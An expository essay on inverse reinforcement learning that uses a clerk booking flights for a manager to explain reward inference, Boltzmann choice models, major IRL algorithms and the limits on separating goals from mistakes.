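# Learning human preferences from observed behaviour, and the gap between the demonstrator and the principal

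## From behaviour to preferences, and from the demonstrator to the principal

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. In artificial intelligence, it has become a way to give a system its goal. Writing the goal by hand is hard when a task involves many considerations. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses the example of driving, where a programmer would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Alternatively, the system can estimate those weights from records of people driving. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL.

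The observer is a system that watches a person, the demonstrator, and infers preferences from that person's behaviour. The principal is the person or body whose preferences the system should serve. The demonstrator and the principal may be the same person, as when a music service learns a listener's taste from what the listener plays, or they may be two people with different interests.

### A clerk, a manager and two airlines

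A clerk books a manager's flights. The clerk picks airline A over airline B on 9 trips out of 10, although B is cheaper. The manager now wants software to take over the bookings, and the software can learn from the clerk's record. The clerk is the demonstrator, the manager is the principal, and the software is the observer.

At least four explanations fit the record. The clerk may know that the manager prefers A. The clerk may pick A out of habit. The booking site may list B on page two of the results, where the clerk seldom looks. Or the clerk may collect air miles on A.

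Software that copied the clerk would make the same bookings in all four cases, but the record would be a good reason for making them only in the first. In the other three, the record contains little information about the manager's taste, and the lower fare is the only known reason to prefer either airline.

### Policies, rewards and planners

To turn such a story into a computation, researchers usually describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices that unfold over time. It consists of:

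- a set of states, the situations that can arise
- a set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action in the current one
- a starting state
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- a reward function R, a numerical score for situations and actions that represents what the person cares about

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything relevant from the past. For the clerk, a state might be the trip to book and the page of results on the screen, and the actions might be booking a listed flight or opening the next page. A modeller who leaves the page out of the state will count B as rejected on days when the clerk never saw it.

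A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. "Book A nine times in ten" is a crude one. The value of a policy is the average, over the ways events may turn out, of the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states and a₀, a₁, a₂ the actions taken in them. An optimal policy has the highest value available. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for such a policy.

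IRL works in the opposite direction. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts with a Markov decision process without a reward function, consisting of the states, the actions, the starting state, the transition function and the discount factor. The observer has to infer the missing reward function, R, from these and the demonstrator's behaviour.

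The planner is the process that turns a person's reward function into a policy, biases included. An ideal reasoner's planner would find the optimal policy, but a real clerk's planner also depends on what the clerk remembers, notices and takes the trouble to check. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, so its designers must assume something about the planner before they can infer the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. Most algorithms assume that people choose optimally or with some random error around the optimum. The true relationship between reward function and behaviour is far more complicated, and Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of it would amount to answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

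### Why not simply copy the demonstrator

Imitation learning avoids the planner. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers train a model to predict a person's action from the recorded situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with IRL, which seeks the reward function that best explains the expert's behaviour. Cloning needs no theory of why people act as they do, which is an advantage because the available theories are poor.

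*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling" on imitation: an imitator reproduces a flawed expert's flaws, and even a perfect imitator only matches the expert. If the clerk wastes money on nine trips out of ten, a perfect copy will too. Doing better requires a standard for judging when another booking would be better, and a reward function provides one. Given a reward function, standard reinforcement learning can search for a policy that matches or beats the expert's, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains.

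If the behavioural model assumes that the demonstrator chooses optimally, then the demonstrator's own policy is optimal under the inferred reward function, and optimising that function in the same setting cannot improve on the demonstrator. Improvement is possible only if the model treats some of the choices as mistakes, and the result then depends heavily on which ones.

The other argument for inferring preferences is that policies transfer poorly to new settings. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of demonstrations collected in a simulator for a machine that must work in the physical world, where reusing the expert's policy can lead to failure. In the clerk's case, if A stops flying a route, "book A" is no longer useful, but weights on price, departure time and airline can still be used to rank the remaining flights.

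How well an inferred reward function transfers to new environments depends on the environments in which the demonstrations were given. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using small artificial decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each problem had ten versions with the same reward function but different transition functions. The methods learned from 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert, and the researchers then tested them on 1,000 new versions. They scored each method by its worst shortfall from the optimum, multiplied by 100, so lower scores are better.

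| What the method learned | Ten versions all very different | Ten versions unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| A policy cloned from one version | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| A reward function inferred from one version | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| A single policy imitated across varied versions | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| A reward function inferred across varied versions | 2.9 to 3.3 | 12.6 to 19.6 |

A reward function inferred from one version did worse than a cloned policy, even though the researchers used it to compute an optimal policy for every new version. Many reward functions can fit demonstrations from a single setting but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Much of the method's success therefore depended on varied demonstrations. In the harder of the two tests, the best results came from carefully choosing the versions in which the expert gave demonstrations. The simulated expert also followed exactly the decision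 rule that the reward-learning method assumed, which no clerk does, so these figures show what a reward function can achieve when the behavioural model is right.

Some uses of IRL don't require the inferred preferences to be true. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose output performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. This is enough for a machine that has to drive about as well as its teacher on the same roads. Skalse and Abate distinguish such uses from attempts to understand a person's motives, which require the inferred preferences to be as faithful as possible. A system that makes decisions on a person's behalf, in situations the person never demonstrated, also has to meet this stricter requirement.

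### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Inferring preferences from choices is older than machine learning, and economists began doing it with a different aim. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that after decades of attempts to remove utility as a psychological quantity, the theory of consumer choice still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". His approach, later called revealed preference, starts from the choices themselves. If a shopper takes A when B is also available, the choice reveals a preference for A over B, and consistency requires that the shopper take B only when A is not available. This requires no account of the shopper's mind. The economist Wade Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that the original intention was to remove mental states such as preference and utility from the theory entirely.

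AI designers who use the idea reverse that intention. They treat choices as evidence of hidden preferences, which they want to learn because the system will act on them. Samuelson's consistency condition is also too strict for records like the clerk's. A single booking of B while A was on sale violates it, unless something about that trip was different. Models such as the Boltzmann rule allow occasional exceptions because they treat better options as more likely, but not certain, to be chosen.

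In a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Stuart Russell (1998) asked machine learning researchers what reward an agent is pursuing, given its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Russell (2000), provided the first methods for answering this question. Two of its three algorithms require the demonstrator's complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed action sequences. All three assume that the behaviour is optimal.

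The problem changed when researchers moved from studying purchases to studying sequences of actions. A buyer chooses from a menu, and the observer can see what the buyer gets. In a sequence, a step may be worth taking only for where it leads. For example, people open the second page of search results to find a result they want, so the observer has to attribute the value of that click to something that comes later.

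Ng and Russell argued for the reward function over the policy because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). They also ran into a problem they called degeneracy, which has occupied the field since. For any given policy, a large set of reward functions makes that policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. They responded by favouring reward functions under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the demonstrator's real preferences may not favour the observed policy so strongly.

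They had two applications in mind: teaching machines skilled behaviour, and discovering what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Neither application has a principal distinct from the demonstrator, and a biologist who infers an animal's reward has no duty to help the animal obtain it.

### The two links

The idea of a principal entered this literature through work on value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match those of the people they serve. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) observed that a robot that learns a person's reward function should not adopt it as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should help that person get coffee, rather than try to get coffee for itself. Their formal model scores the robot by the human's reward, and its definition uses "human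 or principal" to refer to a single party. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses revealed preferences as one possible target for alignment and describes the idea in the first person: the system does what my behaviour reveals that I prefer. In both works, the person observed is also the person the system serves.

When the demonstrator and the principal are different people, the inference takes two steps, first from behaviour to the demonstrator's preferences and then from those to the principal's. If the clerk books A from habit, or because B is on page two, the first step fails, because the bookings reflect routine or page layout more than anything the clerk wants. If the clerk books A for the air miles, the first step succeeds, since the clerk does prefer A, but the second fails. Both succeed if the manager prefers A and the clerk books it for that reason. Both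 can also fail together. A clerk who started booking A for the miles may continue from habit after the scheme has closed, and an observer that took the bookings at face value would then infer a preference that neither person has.

Economists call the second failure the principal-agent problem, in which one party appoints another to act on its behalf but the two have different interests. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) gives everyday examples, including a homeowner with an estate agent and a car owner whose mechanic gains from unnecessary work. Conflicting interests alone are not enough to cause harm. The paper cites the economists Laffont and Martimort, who point out that a principal could control the agent perfectly by contract if the agent had no private information. The clerk does have private information, because the manager has seen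 neither the page of results nor the clerk's air miles account.

Writers on AI have borrowed this framework, usually with a human as principal and the AI system as agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a badly specified objective as a principal-agent problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that human agents have desires of their own, whereas a machine goes wrong only because it lacks information about what the principal wants. Software that learns from a clerk is exposed to both problems, since it has no desire of its own for air miles but can acquire the clerk's.

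*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) divides the task of aligning an agent into three steps: the principal works out her goals, she conveys them to the agent, and the agent translates them into actions. Learning from behaviour can replace the middle step when the principal cannot state her goals fully. When the behaviour is someone else's, the principal has already delegated her goals imperfectly to that person before the agent sees any evidence of them.

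People may disagree about who the principal is. The manager's employer pays for the tickets and could reasonably object to the manager's preference for the more expensive airline. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also other people affected. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes alignment with one principal from alignment with several, whose preferences the system would have to aggregate. In the booking example, the manager is the only principal.

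A better model of the clerk's psychology can improve the inference from the clerk's behaviour to the clerk's preferences, but it doesn't help with the step from those preferences to the principal's. It may even make the bookings worse for the principal. Software that learned the clerk's interest in air miles precisely, and then optimised for it, would book A on every trip instead of nine in ten, as a plain copy of the clerk would, and might prefer longer routes that earn more miles. Imitation limits software to pursuing the demonstrator's aims about as well as the demonstrator does. That limit is a drawback when the demonstrator shares the principal's aims and merely makes mistakes, but it protects the principal when the demonstrator has other aims.

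## How a reward function is computed from observed choices

The booking software has to turn a list of bookings into a reward function before it can serve anyone. Most methods do this by testing many candidate reward functions. For each one, the observer predicts what a person with those preferences would probably do and checks how well the prediction fits the record. It then assigns more probability to the candidates that fit best. The prediction requires a model of behaviour, usually the Boltzmann choice rule.

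### The Boltzmann rule

Under this rule, a person facing a set of options C picks option c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of option c and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality parameter β controls how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best one takes nearly all the probability.

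Psychologists and economists used the Boltzmann rule long before AI researchers did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from the assumption that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice have that average. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, because any other would build in extra assumptions, and this gives the Boltzmann rule. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

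The derivation makes the rule a sensible default for an observer that knows nothing else about the person, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. The rule implies that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but a clerk who never opens page two of the results makes the same mistake however serious it is.

### Working through the clerk's bookings

With only two airlines, the sum in the formula cancels and leaves a ratio:

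P(A) / P(B) = exp(β (r(A) − r(B)))

The clerk books A nine times for every booking of B, so β times the gap in value must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. The record determines only this product. A gap of 2.2 with β at 1 fits as well as a gap of 0.22 with β at 10, so a clerk who cares a lot but books carelessly leaves the same record as one who cares a little and books carefully. More bookings would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise but would not separate β from the gap.

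The simplest solution is to assume a value for β. Alternatively, if fares vary enough to show how big a discount makes the clerk switch to B, the observer can express the preference for A in money, because β cancels out of the ratio between the two weights. The observer still doesn't know how much the clerk cares about money.

Bayes' rule then gives the update:

P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / P(D)

Here D is the record, and P(r) is the prior, or how probable the observer considers r before seeing any bookings. P(D | r) is the likelihood, the probability of the record if r were the true reward function. If the bookings are independent given r, the likelihood is the product of their probabilities given r. Dividing by P(D) makes the results add up to 1.

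Suppose β is 1, nine of the ten recorded bookings are for A, and the observer starts out considering four possible gaps equally likely.

| Gap in favour of A | Predicted share of A | Likelihood of the record | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 10% | 0.0000000009 | almost 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.0010 | 2% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.0387 | 84% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0063 | 14% |

The average gap, weighted by these beliefs, is about 2.5 in favour of A. Software that maximises expected reward would therefore book A on every trip and treat the clerk's one booking of B as a mistake.

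### Three families of algorithm

For sequences of actions, the Boltzmann rule uses Q*(s, a) in place of an option's reward. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Q-value of opening page two therefore includes the value of the better flight that the clerk may find there.

Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and the main algorithms differ in how they deal with this.

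Abbeel and Ng aim only to match the expert's performance. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature averages, the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature averages.
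2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies has nearly the same feature averages as the expert. Its value is therefore close to the expert's under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the "reward function" in step 2 as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner's attempts so far.

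The driving experiment shows that the learned weights can differ from the driver's motives. One of the researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. In one style the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting those in the way. The learned policy closely copied this style, including the collisions, but its weights put a small positive value on collisions, to which the driver was supposed to be indifferent. Nobody had written down a true reward function for the driver, so Abbeel and Ng could judge success only by whether the style looked right and the feature averages agreed.

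Bayesian IRL keeps the whole range of candidates. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an example in which one policy has at least three reasonable explanations, each placing the high reward in a different state. They replaced the single best answer with a probability for every reward function, computed as in the clerk's table but with Q-values in the likelihood:

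P(D | R) = Π [ exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)) ]

The product is over the observed state-action pairs, and the sum is over all actions b available in that state. The formula assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing reward rather than exploring, and follows the same policy throughout. A clerk who is still trying out the booking site in the first week of the job would violate both assumptions.

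The prior can include knowledge about the task. For planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that makes high rewards likely in a few goal states and low rewards likely elsewhere. They also prove that an observer minimizes its expected loss of value, given its remaining uncertainty, by following the best policy for the average reward function. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later showed that most earlier IRL algorithms fit the same framework when interpreted as choosing the single most probable reward function.

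The difficulty is computation, because every new candidate reward function changes the Q-values and the observer has to solve the planning problem again. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves through the space of reward functions in small steps and repairs the previous solution instead of starting again. Even so, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that researchers had used Bayesian IRL only on problems with a few features, often chosen by hand. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still compared its new sampler with PolicyWalk.

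Ramachandran and Amir simulated two kinds of imperfect agent in random problems of 10 to 1,000 states. Because they had generated the rewards themselves, they could compare their estimates with the true rewards, which isn't possible with a real person. Their estimates were closer than those of Ng and Russell's earlier method.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to feature averages but apply the Boltzmann rule to whole paths:

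P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f)

where f lists the feature totals along the path and θ the weights. Among all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrators' feature averages, this one has the highest entropy, at least where actions have certain outcomes. Fitting it is straightforward to describe. If drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways, and it continues in this way for every feature until the averages match.

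The choice between the maximum entropy model and the action-by-action rule matters when routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one place to another. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two share a road before they divide. The action-by-action rule splits the probability equally at each junction, so the first route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. It can give different figures for the return journey. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

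Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. On trips left out of the training data, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The action-by-action rule scored 77.3%, and predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%.

A maximum entropy model of the clerk matches the averages in the clerk's choices, so it books A on nine trips in ten. To improve on the clerk, the system must then take the fitted weights as the clerk's real goal and search for the best booking under them.

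### Corrections and comparisons as choices

People reveal preferences in other ways than by doing a task themselves. They may push a robot's arm aside, switch the machine off, or say which of two attempts they prefer. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices from a set of options, often one that nobody has spelled out. Each option needs a translation into robot behaviour, ψ(c), and the Boltzmann rule then applies as before:

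P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

| What the person does | Options the observer assumes | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every path the person could have taken | This path is better than the rest |
| Compares two attempts | The two attempts | The chosen one is better |
| Pushes the robot | Every push the person could have given | The adjusted path is better than the other possible adjustments |
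| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping here is better than carrying on |

Because every kind of evidence has a likelihood, the observer can multiply the likelihoods together, with a separate β for each kind. In small simulated worlds where people made no mistakes, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward function quickly at first, while comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

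The method's weak point is its assumption about which options were available, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the inference may suffer if the observer assumes the wrong set. If the clerk's set is {A, B}, each booking of A is evidence for A. But if B was on page two and the clerk saw only A, the set is {A}. The formula then gives A a probability of 1 under every reward function, so the booking contains no information about airline preferences.

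Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that all the evidence reflects one reward function. If the clerk makes the bookings and the manager corrects them, the calculation blends their preferences into a single reward function.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from 110 million trips over a road network with about 200 million states. As far as they knew, it was the largest published real-world study of IRL at the time. Learning rewards had a practical advantage over learning a policy, because the system can compute a reward for each stretch of road once, store it, and use an ordinary route-finding algorithm for any destination.

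Barnes and colleagues' algorithm puts the earlier methods on a single scale. It models a driver as weighing all possible paths for the next H steps and then following the single best path to the destination. Setting H to 0 gives a maximum margin method, 1 gives the rule from Bayesian IRL, and infinity gives maximum entropy. A value of 10 gave the most accurate routes. They suggest that people may plan in roughly this way, considering many options nearby and approximating the rest.

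The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues counted a route as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly. For cars worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, for which they had data only in some regions, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24.1%.

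These figures measure how well the system predicts routes, which can improve for reasons unrelated to drivers' preferences. In the nine test cities, weights on general road properties raised exact matches for cars from 42.7% to only 45.5%, while giving every stretch of road its own weight raised them to 49.3%. The weight for a single stretch reflects anything that makes drivers use or avoid it, and can also compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which offset the error and improved the directions, though drivers had no special preference for that stretch.

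The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. Some were presumably following the app's suggestions, in which case the match partly reflects earlier versions of the app. Barnes and colleagues accept that some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences, even after careful data cleaning.

### Language models that learn from example answers

More recent work applies IRL to language models, using written answers as the demonstrations. Engineers normally use such answers for supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that trains the model to reproduce them word by word. With IRL, they alternate between training a reward model to score the demonstrator's answers above the language model's own and training the language model to earn higher scores. Unlike RLHF, this method doesn't need humans to compare outputs.

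*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a small model to summarise online posts. Another language model judged its summaries better than the demonstrator's 33% of the time, up from 24% after fine-tuning alone. The demonstrator was a larger language model trained with RLHF, so any human preferences in its summaries had already passed through one learned reward.

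In a second experiment, on general dialogue, Zeng and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored the better of two answers higher. This is closer to a test of recovered preferences than matching behaviour is. Average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but accuracy on safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing. The reward model learned a good deal about helpful chat from the example conversations, but apparently nothing useful about safety.

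A reward model can also learn to recognise the demonstrator's style instead of what makes the answers good. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by counting the model's own solutions as good examples when the final answer matched the expert's, and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors as bad ones. On school mathematics problems, one model solved 85.8% at the first attempt with this method, against 70.1% with fine-tuning. The method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task when the best of its three versions was chosen for each. In the version whose reward model learned to score every word instead of only the end of the solution, the same model's result on the mathematics problems fell to 38.4%.

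*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses an explicit classifier, called a critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the model's answer to the same question and tries to identify the expert's. The model earns reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. In a simpler design, the critic judged one answer at a time, but training became unstable as the model improved because the critic could only guess. The critic was therefore given both answers and allowed to declare a tie. The method beat the best alternatives that also needed no answer checker, by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and 8.2 on harder mathematics.

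Mathematical answers can be checked against an answer key, regardless of what the experts wanted. Poetry has no answer key, so Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the model's poems with the experts'. The model's win rate was 19.1 points higher than the best alternative's. This is a large improvement as judged by GPT-5, but nobody asked the poets whether the model had learned what they were trying to do.

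## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

The algorithms described so far all assume a planner, usually optimal choice or the Boltzmann rule. Even when that assumption is right, behaviour leaves parts of the reward function undetermined. The problem is much worse if the observer doesn't know the planner, because every reward function then fits the behaviour under some planner.

### Ambiguity with a rational demonstrator

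A reward function is identifiable if enough data would determine it. Some reward functions that fit the data equally well differ only in their units. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

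Other ambiguities depend on the setting. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is worth a little too, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest route to x allows. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the observer learns that y is rewarding and roughly how it compares with x.

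Moving reward from one step to another can also leave every choice unchanged. Suppose the clerk can either book a flight from page one of the results or open page two and book there, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. If we add 9 points for opening page two and subtract 10 from every booking made there, the changes cancel, because the later loss is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The clerk behaves exactly as before, but the new reward function describes someone who enjoys opening page two and dislikes booking from it.

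This is an example of potential shaping. Its general form is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and Φ assigns any number to each state. In the example, Φ is 10 on page two and 0 elsewhere. Along any sequence of states the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. More data from the same setting can't remove this ambiguity, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, drawing on econometric work from 2002. But the cancellation depends on the discount factor. If the software plans with γ = 0.5, the loss shrinks to 5 and opening page two looks 4 points better than it should.

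Behaviour also doesn't show how reward is divided among outcomes that the demonstrator cannot choose between. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, up-right or down-right, and likewise for the other directions. One reward function might give 1 point for each of those three moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, which also averages 1. If both reverse the signs for leftward moves and give nothing for moving straight up or down, they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where the agent moves exactly as intended, the first function makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

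Whether an ambiguity matters depends on where the system will use the reward function.

| Change to the reward function | Same setting | New transition function | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number or add a constant | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead |
| Redistribute reward among chance outcomes | Harmless | Can mislead | Harmless |
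| Change the value of options that an optimal demonstrator passes over, keeping them below the best | Harmless for finding the best policy | Can mislead | Can mislead |

The last row applies only to a demonstrator who never errs. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour following the Boltzmann rule with a known β determines how the demonstrator would rank every policy in that setting, whereas optimal behaviour generally determines only which policies are best. For example, an observer who sees a clerk always book A learns that A is better. If the clerk sometimes booked B by mistake, the observer could also learn how much better A is, provided they knew the rule that produces the mistakes.

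The results for new settings are much less encouraging. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. For every reward function, there are others that fit the original behaviour equally well but differ from it by up to 1 once the transition function changes, even slightly. The same happens when the discount factor changes, unless the demonstrator's actions do not affect what happens next.

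These results concern what an observer can guarantee, but an algorithm may still do well in practice. Designers can also rule out some reward functions in advance. For example, the slippery-grid problem disappears if reward depends only on the state and action, though Skalse and Abate warn that other errors may remain. A rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit doesn't help by itself, because when two of them produce identical behaviour, the rule picks the same one whichever is true.

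Changing the setting on purpose does help. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could redesign the environment freely would need few experiments to identify a rational agent's reward function, apart from its units:

1. Offer the agent a choice between staying in one state and moving to another. Do this for many pairs of states at once, and find the best and worst states by elimination.
2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states.
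3. Adjust the odds of the gamble until the agent is nearly indifferent. The odds then give the value of the state on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. Real experimenters have much less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated 100-square mazes in which the experimenter could only move walls. The best square was worth 10 points, and even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 points on at least one square.

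Alternatively, the observer can use outside information about the reward function. The reward function is exactly identifiable if the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state, a condition that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to van der Laan and colleagues. For the clerk, that might be the policy of booking nothing. The observer can't learn from the bookings that booking nothing is worth zero, and so has to assume it.

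### Any goal fits any behaviour

All these remedies require the observer to know how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions. Without that knowledge, the clerk's record is compatible with opposite preferences.

| Planner | Reward function | Share of bookings for A | What the software should book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule with β = 1 | A is worth 2.2 more than B | 90% | A |
| Reversed Boltzmann rule, which favours worse options | B is worth 2.2 more than A | 90% | B |
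| Habit of booking A nine times in ten, whatever the rewards | A and B are worth the same | 90% | Either |

More bookings of the same kind would not help distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict the same proportions. Nothing in the record excludes the reversed rule, although most people would dismiss it at once.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no behaviour is enough on its own to separate the demonstrator's goals from its mistakes. They assume the observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's complete policy, including what the demonstrator would do in situations that have not yet arisen, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. They define a planner as any function from reward functions to policies. A planner and a reward function fit the demonstrator if the planner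 maps that reward function to the demonstrator's policy.

For any policy π, we can define a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Paired with this planner, every reward function fits the policy, so the policy alone cannot rule any of them out.

Experiments of the kind Amin and Singh propose can't solve this problem. Suppose the manager moves airline B to page one and the clerk starts booking it. The clerk may prefer B and not have seen it before, but a clerk who dislikes B and always picks the worst flight in view would also switch. To conclude that the clerk likes B, the manager has to assume that the clerk tends to pick better flights when they are visible.

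### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might expect it to exclude perverse planners. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. They construct three pairs that fit any policy π:

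- an indifferent planner, which always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. In the indifferent pair, the clerk wants nothing. In the greedy pair, every booking was what the clerk wanted, including the one for B. In the anti-greedy pair, the clerk got every booking wrong. These planners return a single action in each state, but the state can include earlier bookings, so the pairs can also reproduce a clerk who books A nine times and then B.

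The argument that these pairs are simple has three steps:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits π, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a few extra instructions.
2. A program for π becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions, such as "give 1 point for whatever π does".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

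Simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite either, for a similar reason. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice, so it gives the same policy as applying p to R. A program for the pair (p, R) needs only two sign changes to become a program for (−p, −R).

Even without a perverse planner, opposite goals can fit the same behaviour if the observer doesn't know what the demonstrator believes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one holding could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he holds the better cards. For this hand the two goals are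 exact opposites, and both lead her to call. Looking inside Alice's decision process might show which goal she has, but only to an observer who already knows which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

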